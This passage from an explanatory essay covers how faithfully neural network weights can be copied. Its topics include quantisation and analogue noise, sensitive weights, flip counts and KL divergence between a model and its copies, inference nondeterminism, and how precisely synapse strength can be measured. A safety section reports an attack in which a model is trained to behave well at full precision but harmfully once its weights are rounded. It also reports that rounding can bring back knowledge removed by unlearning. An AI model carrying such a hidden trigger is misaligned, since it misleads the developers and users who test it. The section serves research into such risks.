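One reason is that engineers can choose the direction of a rounding error. Take a unit whose two inputs are always equal, so that only the sum of its weights matters, and suppose the loss rises by 50 times the square of the error in that sum. If one weight is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the loss doesn't change. If both are 0.1 too high or both 0.1 too low, it rises by 2. Random errors of this size cancel half the time and add up the other half, so the average rise is 1, as ½σ² tr(H) gives. GPTQ chooses roundings whose errors tend to cancel, which isn't possible with random noise in a chip.

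The errors are also distributed differently. Rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, which is 7.1% of the largest weight. Bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation, about 4%, exceeds that limit for about one weight in twelve. If a weight is 1% of the largest, rounding changes it to zero, an error of only 1%, while the noise would usually be larger than the weight and could easily reverse its sign.

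Training with rounding can also make a network depend on particular rounded values, which Büchel and colleagues describe as overfitting to errors that never change. They suspect that this is why their model trained with 4-bit rounding lost 5 points under noise.

### Where hardware-aware training falls short

Read noise that adds to the signal is one of the easier hardware faults to train for. In the experiments of *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026), training compensated for it fully, and the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights, stayed correct on average. Some other distortions made the gradient collapse, even when they were the same every time, and simulating them during training was not enough to compensate.

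The network's design also matters. *AnalogNAS-Bench* (2025) compares many small designs on simulated analogue hardware. About 80% of the designs exceeded 80% accuracy after hardware-aware training, but some that had scored above 90% on ordinary hardware fell below 20% with noise and stayed below 40% after this training. Two designs with the same number of each operation could differ in robustness, so the way the operations are connected must also matter.

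Training methods have improved networks' tolerance to noise. *Noisy Machines* (2020) combined noise with distillation and reported up to twice the noise tolerance of the best earlier attempts. It attributes the remaining loss in performance to noise reducing the information that a network's output carries about its input, which leaves the network less capacity to learn.

### Which weights matter most?

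If a few weights cause most of the damage, a copyist could write those precisely and be less careful with the rest. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, looked for such weights in two small networks. They simulated many chips with random programming errors and recorded each chip's output. For each weight in turn, they sorted the chips into 50 groups according to the value stored for that weight. If the average output differs between the groups, the weight matters. Its Sobol' index is the share of the variation in output that it explains on its own:

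Sᵢ = (variance of the average output for each value of wᵢ) / (total variance of the output)

The first network detects bright spots in satellite images and has 10,696 weights. Across 50,000 simulated chips, only 209 weights had an effect distinguishable from statistical noise, and the top ten explained about half of the variation. Eight of those ten were in the first layer.

The second network sorts pictures into ten categories and has 174,128 weights. Programming errors of 2.5% of the maximum conductance reduced its accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. After simulating 750,000 chips, Portone and colleagues found that 1,205 weights stood out, 768 of them in one early layer. Together, these weights explained only about 28% of the variation. They think much of the rest comes from combinations of errors, which this index does not measure.

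Writing those 1,205 weights precisely should make the chips more alike, but it may not recover most of the lost 21 points. The index explains why some chips do better than others. If the error in every weight slightly lowers accuracy, the losses add up to a large average drop that is nearly the same on every chip, and no single weight will stand out. The team has not yet tested how much the extra precision helps.

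### Experts and attention

Ranking whole parts of the network is more practical for larger models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain sub-networks called experts. It simulates programming noise based on IBM's chip and averages the results over 32 random draws. The table shows the average accuracy of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, when some parts stay digital. Without noise, OLMoE scores 63.2%.

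| Parts kept digital | Share of weights | Normal noise | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1 | 58.5 | 49.7 |
| Attention and output layers | 5.4% | 62.0 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
| Those and an eighth of the experts | 17.0% | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| Those and a quarter of the experts | 28.7% | 62.5 | 61.8 | 59.6 |

The fully analogue model follows the curvature formula closely. It loses 2.1 points at normal noise, so a square law predicts losses of 4.8 and 13.3 points at the higher noise levels. The simulations gave 4.7 and 13.4. Phi-3-mini departed from the square law at only one and a half times the normal noise, so the range over which the formula works has to be measured for each model.

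The attention layers hold 3.9% of OLMoE's weights, and the seven-eighths of the experts with the smallest weights hold 81.5%. Making only the attention layers analogue did more harm than making those experts analogue. Every token passes through the attention layers, while an error in one expert affects only the tokens sent to it.

The experts to protect are those with the largest weights, measured by the length √(w₁² + w₂² + …) of each unit's list of weights. Choosing them this way worked better than choosing the experts that the model uses most often. In a simplified model, experts for common tokens provably develop larger weights, and so receive more noise. If the rarer of two kinds of token makes up 10% of cases, protecting the experts for the common kind lets the other experts tolerate about nine times as much noise. Real text is far more complicated than the simplified model, so the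 simulations are better evidence than the proof.

Keeping even 5.4% of the weights digital cuts the estimated number of tokens per unit of energy from about 23,900 to 124, which is still twelve times the figure for a fully digital system.

Noise also affects the values that a model stores while it reads a text. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective KV Cache Protection* that errors did the most harm in the values for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Storing those values digitally lowered average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 33.9 to 12.0 across nine models, compared with 11.1 without noise. Someone copying the weights doesn't need to reproduce these temporary values, but a chip that stores them poorly can make a good copy of the weights look bad.

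### Single weights and single bits

A network that tolerates small errors in all its weights may still fail because of a large error in one. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight of the language model Llama-7B to zero destroyed its ability to write sensible text. They called such parameters "super weights". Noise of 8% would leave a super weight mostly intact, but a broken device that reads as zero would erase it. Anyone copying a network should therefore check for broken devices separately, because the average error over billions of weights would not reveal one.

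In digital memory, the damage depends on which bit changes. If a weight of −0.75 is stored in BF16, flipping the last bit of its mantissa changes it to about −0.754, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit of its exponent raises the exponent field from 126 to 254 and turns the weight into roughly −2.6 × 10³⁸. Almost any input to that weight then produces an enormous output, which swamps everything else in the layer. An analogue device cannot produce such a large error, because its conductance cannot leave its physical range.

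Integer formats also limit the damage, but an attacker can still find vulnerable bits. In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues attacked a version of ResNet-18 that stored its weights as 8-bit integers, about 93 million bits in all. They used the gradient to search for the most damaging bits, and flipping 13 of them reduced the network's accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%.

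## Does an approximate copy behave like the original?

Suppose that a language model and its 4-bit copy answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, point out that the copy may still have lost 15 of the original's correct answers and gained 15 others:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 15 |
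| Original wrong | 15 | 10 |

A flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so there are 30 flips here. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues proposed counting flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), because losses and gains cancel out in the total score. Rababah and colleagues measure correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right, which is 60% here. If the two accuracies are A and B and the correctness agreement is C, the share of flips is A + B − 2C.

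Two models that each score 75 can differ by 0 to 50 flips. Two unrelated models with that score would differ by 37.5 flips on average (2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 100), so the copy in the table is only a little closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. Neither the score nor the flip count changes when one wrong answer replaces another.

### Comparing probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and these can shift a good deal before the most probable token changes. The usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence,

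KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the original's probability for a token and q is the copy's. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and its unit is the nat. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only options, and the copy lowers "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8. Then:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

If the copy instead lowers "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45, the KL divergence is only 0.020 nats, but the answer changes to "no". Total variation, another measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it is 0.1 in both cases.

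Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well these measures predict changed choices, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. She ran each copy and its original on the same text and checked at every position whether they had the same most probable token. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means about 5% of tokens change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar ratio, 0.92, for rounded models that choose from a fixed list of options, but reports that total variation predicted changed choices poorly when parts of a model were deleted.

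KL divergence is harder to interpret. The share of changed tokens is roughly its square root times a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median divergence of 0.108 nats, which could mean that anywhere from about 4% to 19% of tokens changed. At 2 bits, between 94% and 100% of tokens changed.

The square root arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability. If the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a shift of 0.1 gives 0.020 nats and a shift of 0.05 gives 0.005, so halving the shift divides the KL divergence by about four. A fall in KL divergence can therefore overstate how much a copy has improved. Quantisation-aware training cut one model family's divergence to between 29% and 57% of the level from rounding after training, but the number of changed tokens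 fell only to between 55% and 77%.

Counting changed tokens doesn't show how much the changes matter. Almeida Felicio deleted weights from Gemma-3-4B by two methods. They gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same number of changed tokens, but one lowered the model's score in school mathematics by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### How many answers change at each precision?

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of five models to between 8 and 2 bits. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks. The "mixed" copy stores its most sensitive weights at higher precision.

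| Version | Accuracy (%) | Flips (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 77.3 | – | – |
| 8-bit | 77.1 | 1.1 | 0.017 |
| 6-bit | 77.7 | 1.6 | 0.031 |
| 4-bit, mixed | 77.1 | 2.7 | 0.052 |
| 4-bit, uniform | 77.2 | 4.1 | 0.215 |
| 2-bit | 74.6 | 10.7 | 0.257 |

The two 4-bit copies have almost the same score, but the uniform one has half as many flips again and four times the total variation. (Total variation and flips don't match here because Qamar and colleagues measured total variation only for the first token after the question, whereas the model's choice depended on the probability of each whole answer.)

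A higher score can accompany an even bigger change. On a set of true-or-false questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 62.2% at 2 bits, while 72% of its answers flipped. The correct answer is "true" for 62.2% of these questions, so the 2-bit copy had almost certainly begun to answer "true" every time. A model's output probabilities can also change without any flips. Two smaller models answered "true" to every question at every precision, so they never flipped, but their total variation reached 0.27 or more at 2 bits.

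Even an 8-bit copy of a very small model can answer many questions differently from the original. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and Kevin T (2026) gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The 8-bit copy gave a different answer to 5.0% of the questions, about 420, while accuracy moved from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions. At 4 bits, half of the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

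Rababah and colleagues measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original model and its reduced-precision copy answer correctly, for four models at 8 bits down to 2. On school science questions, Mistral-7B's agreement was 67.8% at 8 bits, 68.0% at 4 and 65.3% at 2, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 57.3% at 8 bits to 50.2% at 2. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for the 6-bit Mistral, from which they infer a flip rate of 31.8%. That figure wrongly includes questions that both versions got wrong. Using the reported accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the share of questions that only one version answered correctly is 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%.

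Even 15.4% probably overstates the effect of rounding. Most of the difference appears between the original and its 8-bit copy, and going from 8 bits to 4 changes almost nothing. Qamar and colleagues found flips on only 0.3% to 1.3% of questions for an 8-bit copy of the same model, though on other benchmarks. Perhaps Rababah and colleagues ran the original with different software or prompts than the copies.

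A copy can also score about as well as the original but make different kinds of mistakes. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) compares five models at 32, 16 and 4 bits and reports that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The researchers used a larger language model to judge the written reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, skipped steps accounted for 44% of the failures at full precision and 78% at 4 bits, while early errors carried through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to almost none. Correct answers with incomplete reasoning fell from 32.0% to 19.2%.

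The evidence is better for skipped steps than for spreading slips. A second model that judged a sample agreed with the first on 81% of the skipped steps but on none of the 36 spreading slips. Oladri and colleagues also think that small models are more likely to change their reasoning. But one of the two models that changed significantly, Llama-3.1-8B, had already changed at 16 bits, and it is larger than two of the three models that did not change.

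### One changed word

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed token can alter everything after it. If each token in a copy's output has an independent 1% chance of being changed, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of coming out identical (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Changes tend to cluster, so the real chances are probably higher. An answer with different wording may still reach the same conclusion.

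Such changes have the most room to build up in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights to its 3-bit copy, token by token on the same text. The two models differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. Where words like "Wait" appear, the original usually spreads probability over several possible words, so a small error in the weights can change which one it picks. These words also tend to open a new line of reasoning.

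Rounding the weights to 4 bits barely changed the model's accuracy or the length of its reasoning. Rounding them to 3 bits with a method called AWQ cut its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With GPTQ, another rounding method, the 3-bit model had 71.6% accuracy and averaged 6,800 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, and one with 14 billion weights lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ.

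The 3-bit AWQ copy often found the right answer and then abandoned it. The original did this on 19 of the 500 problems and the copy on 139, more than half of the copy's errors. Lotfi and colleagues then made 50 hesitation words less likely. Across five models, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. At least some of the lost accuracy therefore came from failing to stop rather than from being unable to solve the problem.

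At 2 bits, models often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B solved only 17.2% of the same mathematics problems. The score rose to 74.2% with a program that detects loops and then either accepts an answer the copy had already given or passes the problem to the 16-bit model. Part of that gain came from the 16-bit model.

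A short limit on output length can hide these loops. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the original Qwen3-32B answered more hard science questions correctly. Its 2-bit copy wrote much more but scored about the same.

The settings for choosing tokens also affect how closely a copy matches its original. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, ran Qwen3-4B and a 3-bit copy of it at a sampling temperature of 0.6, and found that the copy reached the length limit in 83.7% of its responses, compared with 2.6% for the original. They then raised the copy's temperature to 1.01, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and turned off a filter that removes the least likely ones. The copy's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.7% to 51.0%, and across all their tests its text became more like the original's. A copy run with the original's settings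 may therefore behave less like the original than it could.

### Safety and removed knowledge

A copy's scores in mathematics and science reveal little about whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Büchel and colleagues found that analogue noise can change how often a model refuses them. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues tested compressed models, including some with rounded weights, for problems such as toxicity, bias and leaks of private information. The 4-bit copies largely matched the originals, but the 3-bit copies did much worse.

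Qamar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bruce Changlong Xu and colleagues in which quantisation destroyed a model's safety training but left its accuracy almost unchanged. The quantisation rounded the model's working memory of the text, not its weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about copies of weights. An attacker can also exploit rounding. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) how to train a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user rounds its weights.

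Rounding can bring back knowledge that a developer has removed. Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material, which is called unlearning. They change the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, and the levels of a 4-bit format are 0.1 apart. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. In an 8-bit format covering the same range, the levels are about 0.006 apart and the two values stay distinct.

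In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. After unlearning with methods designed to protect general ability, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. In this respect, a 4-bit copy can behave more like the model before unlearning than like the model it was copied from.

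### How far does the original differ from itself?

The same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even if it always takes the most probable token.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of these differences to the order in which computers add numbers. Rounding makes a total depend on this order, as in the BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

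When a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause is mostly not that the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, though this is a common explanation. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and got the same bits every time.

When the same prompt gets slightly different results, the usual cause is batch size. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects how it divides up long sums. With a large batch, one core might add all the terms of a sum in order. With a small batch, several cores might each add a part and then combine the results. The results can therefore differ between busy and quiet times.

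Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. This produced 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article about the work. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, according to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. At the next token, 992 continued one way and 8 another, and the responses diverged further after that.

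The solution is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. That mode reduced the number of different outputs in 50 trials from as many as 18 to one.

Fixing the order makes a model slower, by about 34% according to Morph. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A fixed order on one machine also doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of processor or with another version of the software. To get the same result there, engineers also have to fix the arithmetic across machines, as Cooper and colleagues did for the linear layers.

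When a model's two leading tokens have exactly the same score, even a tiny change in the arithmetic can decide which comes first. Almeida Felicio found such ties with BF16 at a median of 1.2% of steps, and at up to 6.2% for some combinations of model and text. Calculating the final scores with 32-bit numbers avoids most of them.

When a copy is nearly perfect, the computed KL divergence between its outputs and the original's can be unreliable. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. PyTorch returned exactly zero for two distributions with a true divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁹, and it sometimes returned negative values, which are mathematically impossible. For simple distributions, most results were wrong by at least 1% once the true divergence fell to about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit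 numbers, or about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. A typical 4-bit copy has a divergence of around 0.1 nats, far above either threshold. Comparing the outputs bit by bit is a safer test for a copy that might be exact.

### What would count as a behavioural copy?

To test whether a copy behaves like the original, an engineer could collect prompts from the copy's intended use and run the original on them twice, in different batches and on each type of machine that people will use. The number of answers that change between the two runs is the baseline. The copy passes if its answers to the same prompts differ from the original's about as rarely as the original's answers differ between runs.

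Suppose the original changes 20 of 2,000 answers between runs. A copy that changes 26 could easily be as good, because a count of 20 typically varies by about √20, or 4.5, from one test to the next. A copy that changes 60 is clearly different. If the original never changes an answer, the copy shouldn't either, but a test that finds no changes can't rule out a low rate of change. When 1,000 answers all match, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 matching answers.

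The test should be stricter for some uses than for others. Software that stores a model's answers for reuse, or that checks whether an update has changed anything, may need every token to match. For long answers, only a bitwise copy of the weights run with fixed arithmetic is likely to achieve this. A copy of a model that sorts messages into categories only has to choose the same category as the original. An 8-bit copy that differs from the original on 1% of messages might be good enough, if that rate is acceptable or the original's own answers vary as much.

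A test of a reasoning model should allow the model's full output length and compare how long the copies reason and how often they loop. Safety tests have to use the rounded copy, because refusals can change and knowledge removed by unlearning can return while other scores stay the same. Testing only the full-precision original would also miss an attack like the one Egashira and colleagues demonstrated.

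Even a fairly poor copy is useful in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the original keeps only those it would have generated itself. A copy whose tokens are rejected more often slows the process, but the original still determines the text. Almeida Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from the total variation with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%, so an engineer can estimate how useful such a copy will be before using it.

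## How precisely can the strength of a synapse be measured?

A brain's nearest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, which is how much a signal from one neuron changes the voltage of the next. When an electrical pulse, or spike, arrives along the first neuron's output fibre (its axon), the synapse may release packets of a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in one of the second neuron's receiving branches (its dendrites). As with other analogue weights, a copy can match a synapse's strength only within a tolerance.

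Strength depends on the number of sites that can release a packet (N), the probability that a site releases one when a spike arrives (P), and the response to a single packet (Q). If the sites act independently, then

- average response = NPQ
- standard deviation = Q√(NP(1 − P))

The two synapses in this table have the same average response.

| Synapse | N | P | Q | Average response | Standard deviation | Spikes with no response |
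|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2 | 0.25 mV | 0.3 mV | 0.24 mV | 26% |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 mV | 0.3 mV | 0.17 mV | 16% |

Two synapses can have the same average response but different probabilities of releasing neurotransmitter. An artificial network would give them the same weight, but they would behave differently in a brain. During a rapid burst of spikes, synapses with a low release probability grow markedly stronger before they weaken, while those with a high one weaken quickly, as Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*.

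### Recording a few synapses

To measure strength directly, researchers insert glass electrodes into two connected neurons, make one fire and record the voltage in the other. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues did this in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope (*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, 2021). Schuhknecht (2019), a member of the team, reports in *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* that they recorded from 59 connected pairs of neurons, but only ten met their standards for both the recording and the images. Most of the others failed because the dye that marks the cells had not filled them well enough. The ten connections that remained contained 16 synapses.

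The average response of a connection can be measured quite well. A connection with 7 release sites, a release probability of 0.6 and a response of 0.28 millivolts per packet is close to the team's average estimates. Its responses average 1.2 millivolts with a standard deviation of 0.36, so 200 repetitions reduce the error in the average to about 2%. But the average can change during the recording. The team used only stable stretches, and even in these it could differ from the starting level by up to 30%.

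The three components are much less certain because many combinations of them produce similar responses. Schuhknecht estimated 6.9 release sites per connection, with average bounds of 4.1 and 17.8. The bounds on the response to one packet averaged 0.11 and 0.70 millivolts.

Holler and colleagues concluded that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average. An earlier study of rat cortex, described in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, had found one site per synapse. Schuhknecht suspects that most earlier researchers counted too many synapses because they relied on light microscopes. In his own experiments, most contacts that looked like synapses under a light microscope were not synapses.

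### From size to strength

An electron microscope can image every synapse in a block of tissue, but the tissue is dead, so the images show each synapse's size and shape but not how it responds to signals. Many excitatory synapses sit on a spine, a tiny knob on the dendrite. Researchers measure the volume of the spine's head or the area of the postsynaptic density, a dark patch of proteins on the receiving side of the synapse.

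Across the ten connections, the total area of these patches had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average response. Each extra 0.1 square micrometres of area was associated with a response about 0.8 millivolts larger. The correlation remained after the team corrected for signals weakening on their way to the cell body. With so few connections, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The ten also had stronger responses than the connections the team had to leave out.

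If size and strength both follow bell curves (after a suitable change of scale), a correlation r means that one carries −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information about the other. That is about half a bit for a correlation of 0.73 and 1.4 bits for 0.93. Some of the scatter comes from recording errors, so the true correlation may be higher. But on this evidence, someone who knows only a synapse's size can do little more than classify it as weak or strong.

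Variation in release probability probably explains part of the scatter. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that responses in rat cortex varied 20-fold between connections and depended only weakly on the number of synapses. Simulations suggested that differences in release probability were the main cause. In the mouse experiments, larger synapses tended to have a higher release probability, but the correlation was only 0.62.

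Release probability is also difficult to measure at single synapses. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) describes a way to measure it with a fluorescent dye that can be made visible under an electron microscope. Synapses must take up the dye while they are alive, so the method cannot recover release probabilities from tissue already preserved without the dye.

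The relation between size and strength also differs between types of synapse. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* examined a giant synapse in the auditory system of young animals and found that strength grew roughly with the cube root of the area filled with transmitter. Doubling the area would therefore raise the strength by about a quarter, whereas it would double the strength if the two were proportional.

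### Pairs with a shared history

Bartol and colleagues found a way to estimate how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. Experience changes synapses according to the activity of the neurons on both sides. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, and both have had nearly the same history of activity. If plasticity (the process that adjusts synapses) were perfectly precise, they should be the same size. Any difference between them puts an upper limit on how imprecise plasticity is.

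The team reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. It contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay entirely inside the block. Ten pairs of spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and the team found seven more such pairs in tissue from two other rats. They left out a group of three synapses that shared one unusually large axon terminal.

For each pair, the team calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their average. The median was 0.083, so a typical pair differed by about 18%, as volumes of 0.100 and 0.118 cubic micrometres do. Small spines matched as closely as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites had a coefficient of 0.39 and matched no better than spines paired at random. Seventeen random pairs would match as well as the real ones only about once in 5,000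 tries.

Measurement error was small by comparison. Two people measured every spine in the main block twice, and the median error was about 1%.

The match is surprising because each spike gives the synapse such an unreliable signal. Suppose a synapse responds to a spike with probability p. The number of spikes it has to average to reach a given coefficient of variation is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

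For a release probability of p = 0.2 and a coefficient of variation of 0.083, the formula gives 581 spikes, or nearly ten minutes at one spike per second. The true averaging time must be longer, since the formula ignores every source of randomness except release. Bartol and colleagues suggest the enzyme CaMKII, which adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours, as a possible mechanism for the averaging.

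Someone recording from such a synapse has to average for just as long. Measuring its response probability to within 1% would take 40,000 spikes, or about 11 hours at one spike per second, and the synapse may well change in that time.

### How 8% became 4.7 bits

Bartol and colleagues then asked how many different sizes fit between the smallest spine and the largest if each size is blurred by 8.3%:

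1. They chose a spacing at which a spine would be assigned to the correct size 69% of the time. This puts neighbouring sizes about two standard deviations apart, so each is 17% larger than the one before.
2. The largest head volume was 60 times the smallest. The number of 17% steps in that range is ln 60 / ln 1.17, or about 26.
3. Telling 26 sizes apart takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits.

The 69% standard is common in studies of perception but very lax for data storage. If the levels are 12 standard deviations apart, as they were earlier for analogue weights, the same formula gives only 6 sizes, or 2.6 bits.

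The 8.3% is also probably too low. To calculate each pair's standard deviation, the team divided by the number of spines, 2. Because the average comes from the same two spines, the usual correction is to divide by 1 instead, which raises the 8.3% to 12%. That alone would reduce the count to 19 sizes, or 4.3 bits. Taking the median also lowers the estimate, because with bell-curve errors the median difference is smaller than the standard deviation. Correcting for both raises the error to about 17% and reduces the count to 13 or 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits.

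However, plasticity may control more than head volume. The spines' neck diameters also matched closely within pairs, although they were only weakly related to head volume. The estimate of 4.7 bits leaves out any information stored in neck diameter.

### Other counts

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue using the corrected coefficient of 0.12. They sorted the spines by volume and put the smallest in a bin with all those that differed from it by less than this amount, then started a new bin with the next spine. This produced 24 bins. The entropy would be 4.59 bits if every bin were equally full, but it is 4.1 bits because some bins hold far more spines than others.

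The new method is less affected by unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from another study raised its count of sizes from 24 to 25. The old method's count jumped to 39, because that method fills the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, even where there are no spines.

But each bin is about 18.5% wide, and two spines with the same history typically differ by 18%, so they will often land in different bins. The entropy counts this difference as information, though it is noise. Another method is to compare the spread of all the spines with the error in one. If the logarithms of the volumes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.86, and an error of 0.12 gives log₂(0.86/0.12), or 2.8 bits.

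Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, arrived at similar figures by a different route. They collected spine sizes from many mammals and brain regions and estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine from volumes and areas, including 2.7 to 2.8 bits for volumes in rat hippocampus. They didn't use pairs. They took the smallest meaningful difference in size from a model of random changes in actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape:

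Δ = 0.226 × V^(5/6)

where V is the average volume in cubic micrometres. For an average of 0.031, as in the block above, Δ is about 0.0125, or 40% of the average spine. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, since changing the noise by half can change the number of bits by as much as 40%.

| Estimate for rat hippocampus | Error or smallest difference | Sizes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 8.3% of volume | 26 | 4.7 |
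| The same, with levels 12 standard deviations apart | 8.3% of volume | 6 | 2.6 |
| The same, with both corrections to the error | 17% of volume | 13–14 | 3.8 |
| Samavat and colleagues | 12% of volume | 24 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Karbowski and Urban | about 0.0125 µm³ | 6–7 | 2.7–2.8 |

All the rows describe the same part of the brain, and most are based on the same spines, so they differ mainly in the definition of noise and the allowed error rate. Around 3 bits seems the most reasonable estimate of how much information about a spine's history one could recover from its volume.

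Other regions may store less. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, counted only 5 synapse sizes (2 bits) in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Thirty minutes after stimulation that strengthens synapses, they counted 10 sizes (3 bits), and the increase lasted at least two hours. The number of bits per synapse can therefore change.

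### Spines that change by themselves

Spines also change size and disappear even when an animal is not obviously learning anything. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years. In 2015, Alessio Attardo and colleagues watched spines in the hippocampus of live mice and estimated an average lifetime of one to two weeks. If the average is ten days and every spine is equally likely to disappear on any day, about half of them are gone after a week.

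Activity does not explain all changes in synapses. In 2008, Nobuaki Yasumatsu and colleagues blocked the receptors that trigger plasticity in slices of rat hippocampus, and the spines still fluctuated in volume from day to day. Larger synapses also outlast smaller ones regardless of activity, according to *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*.

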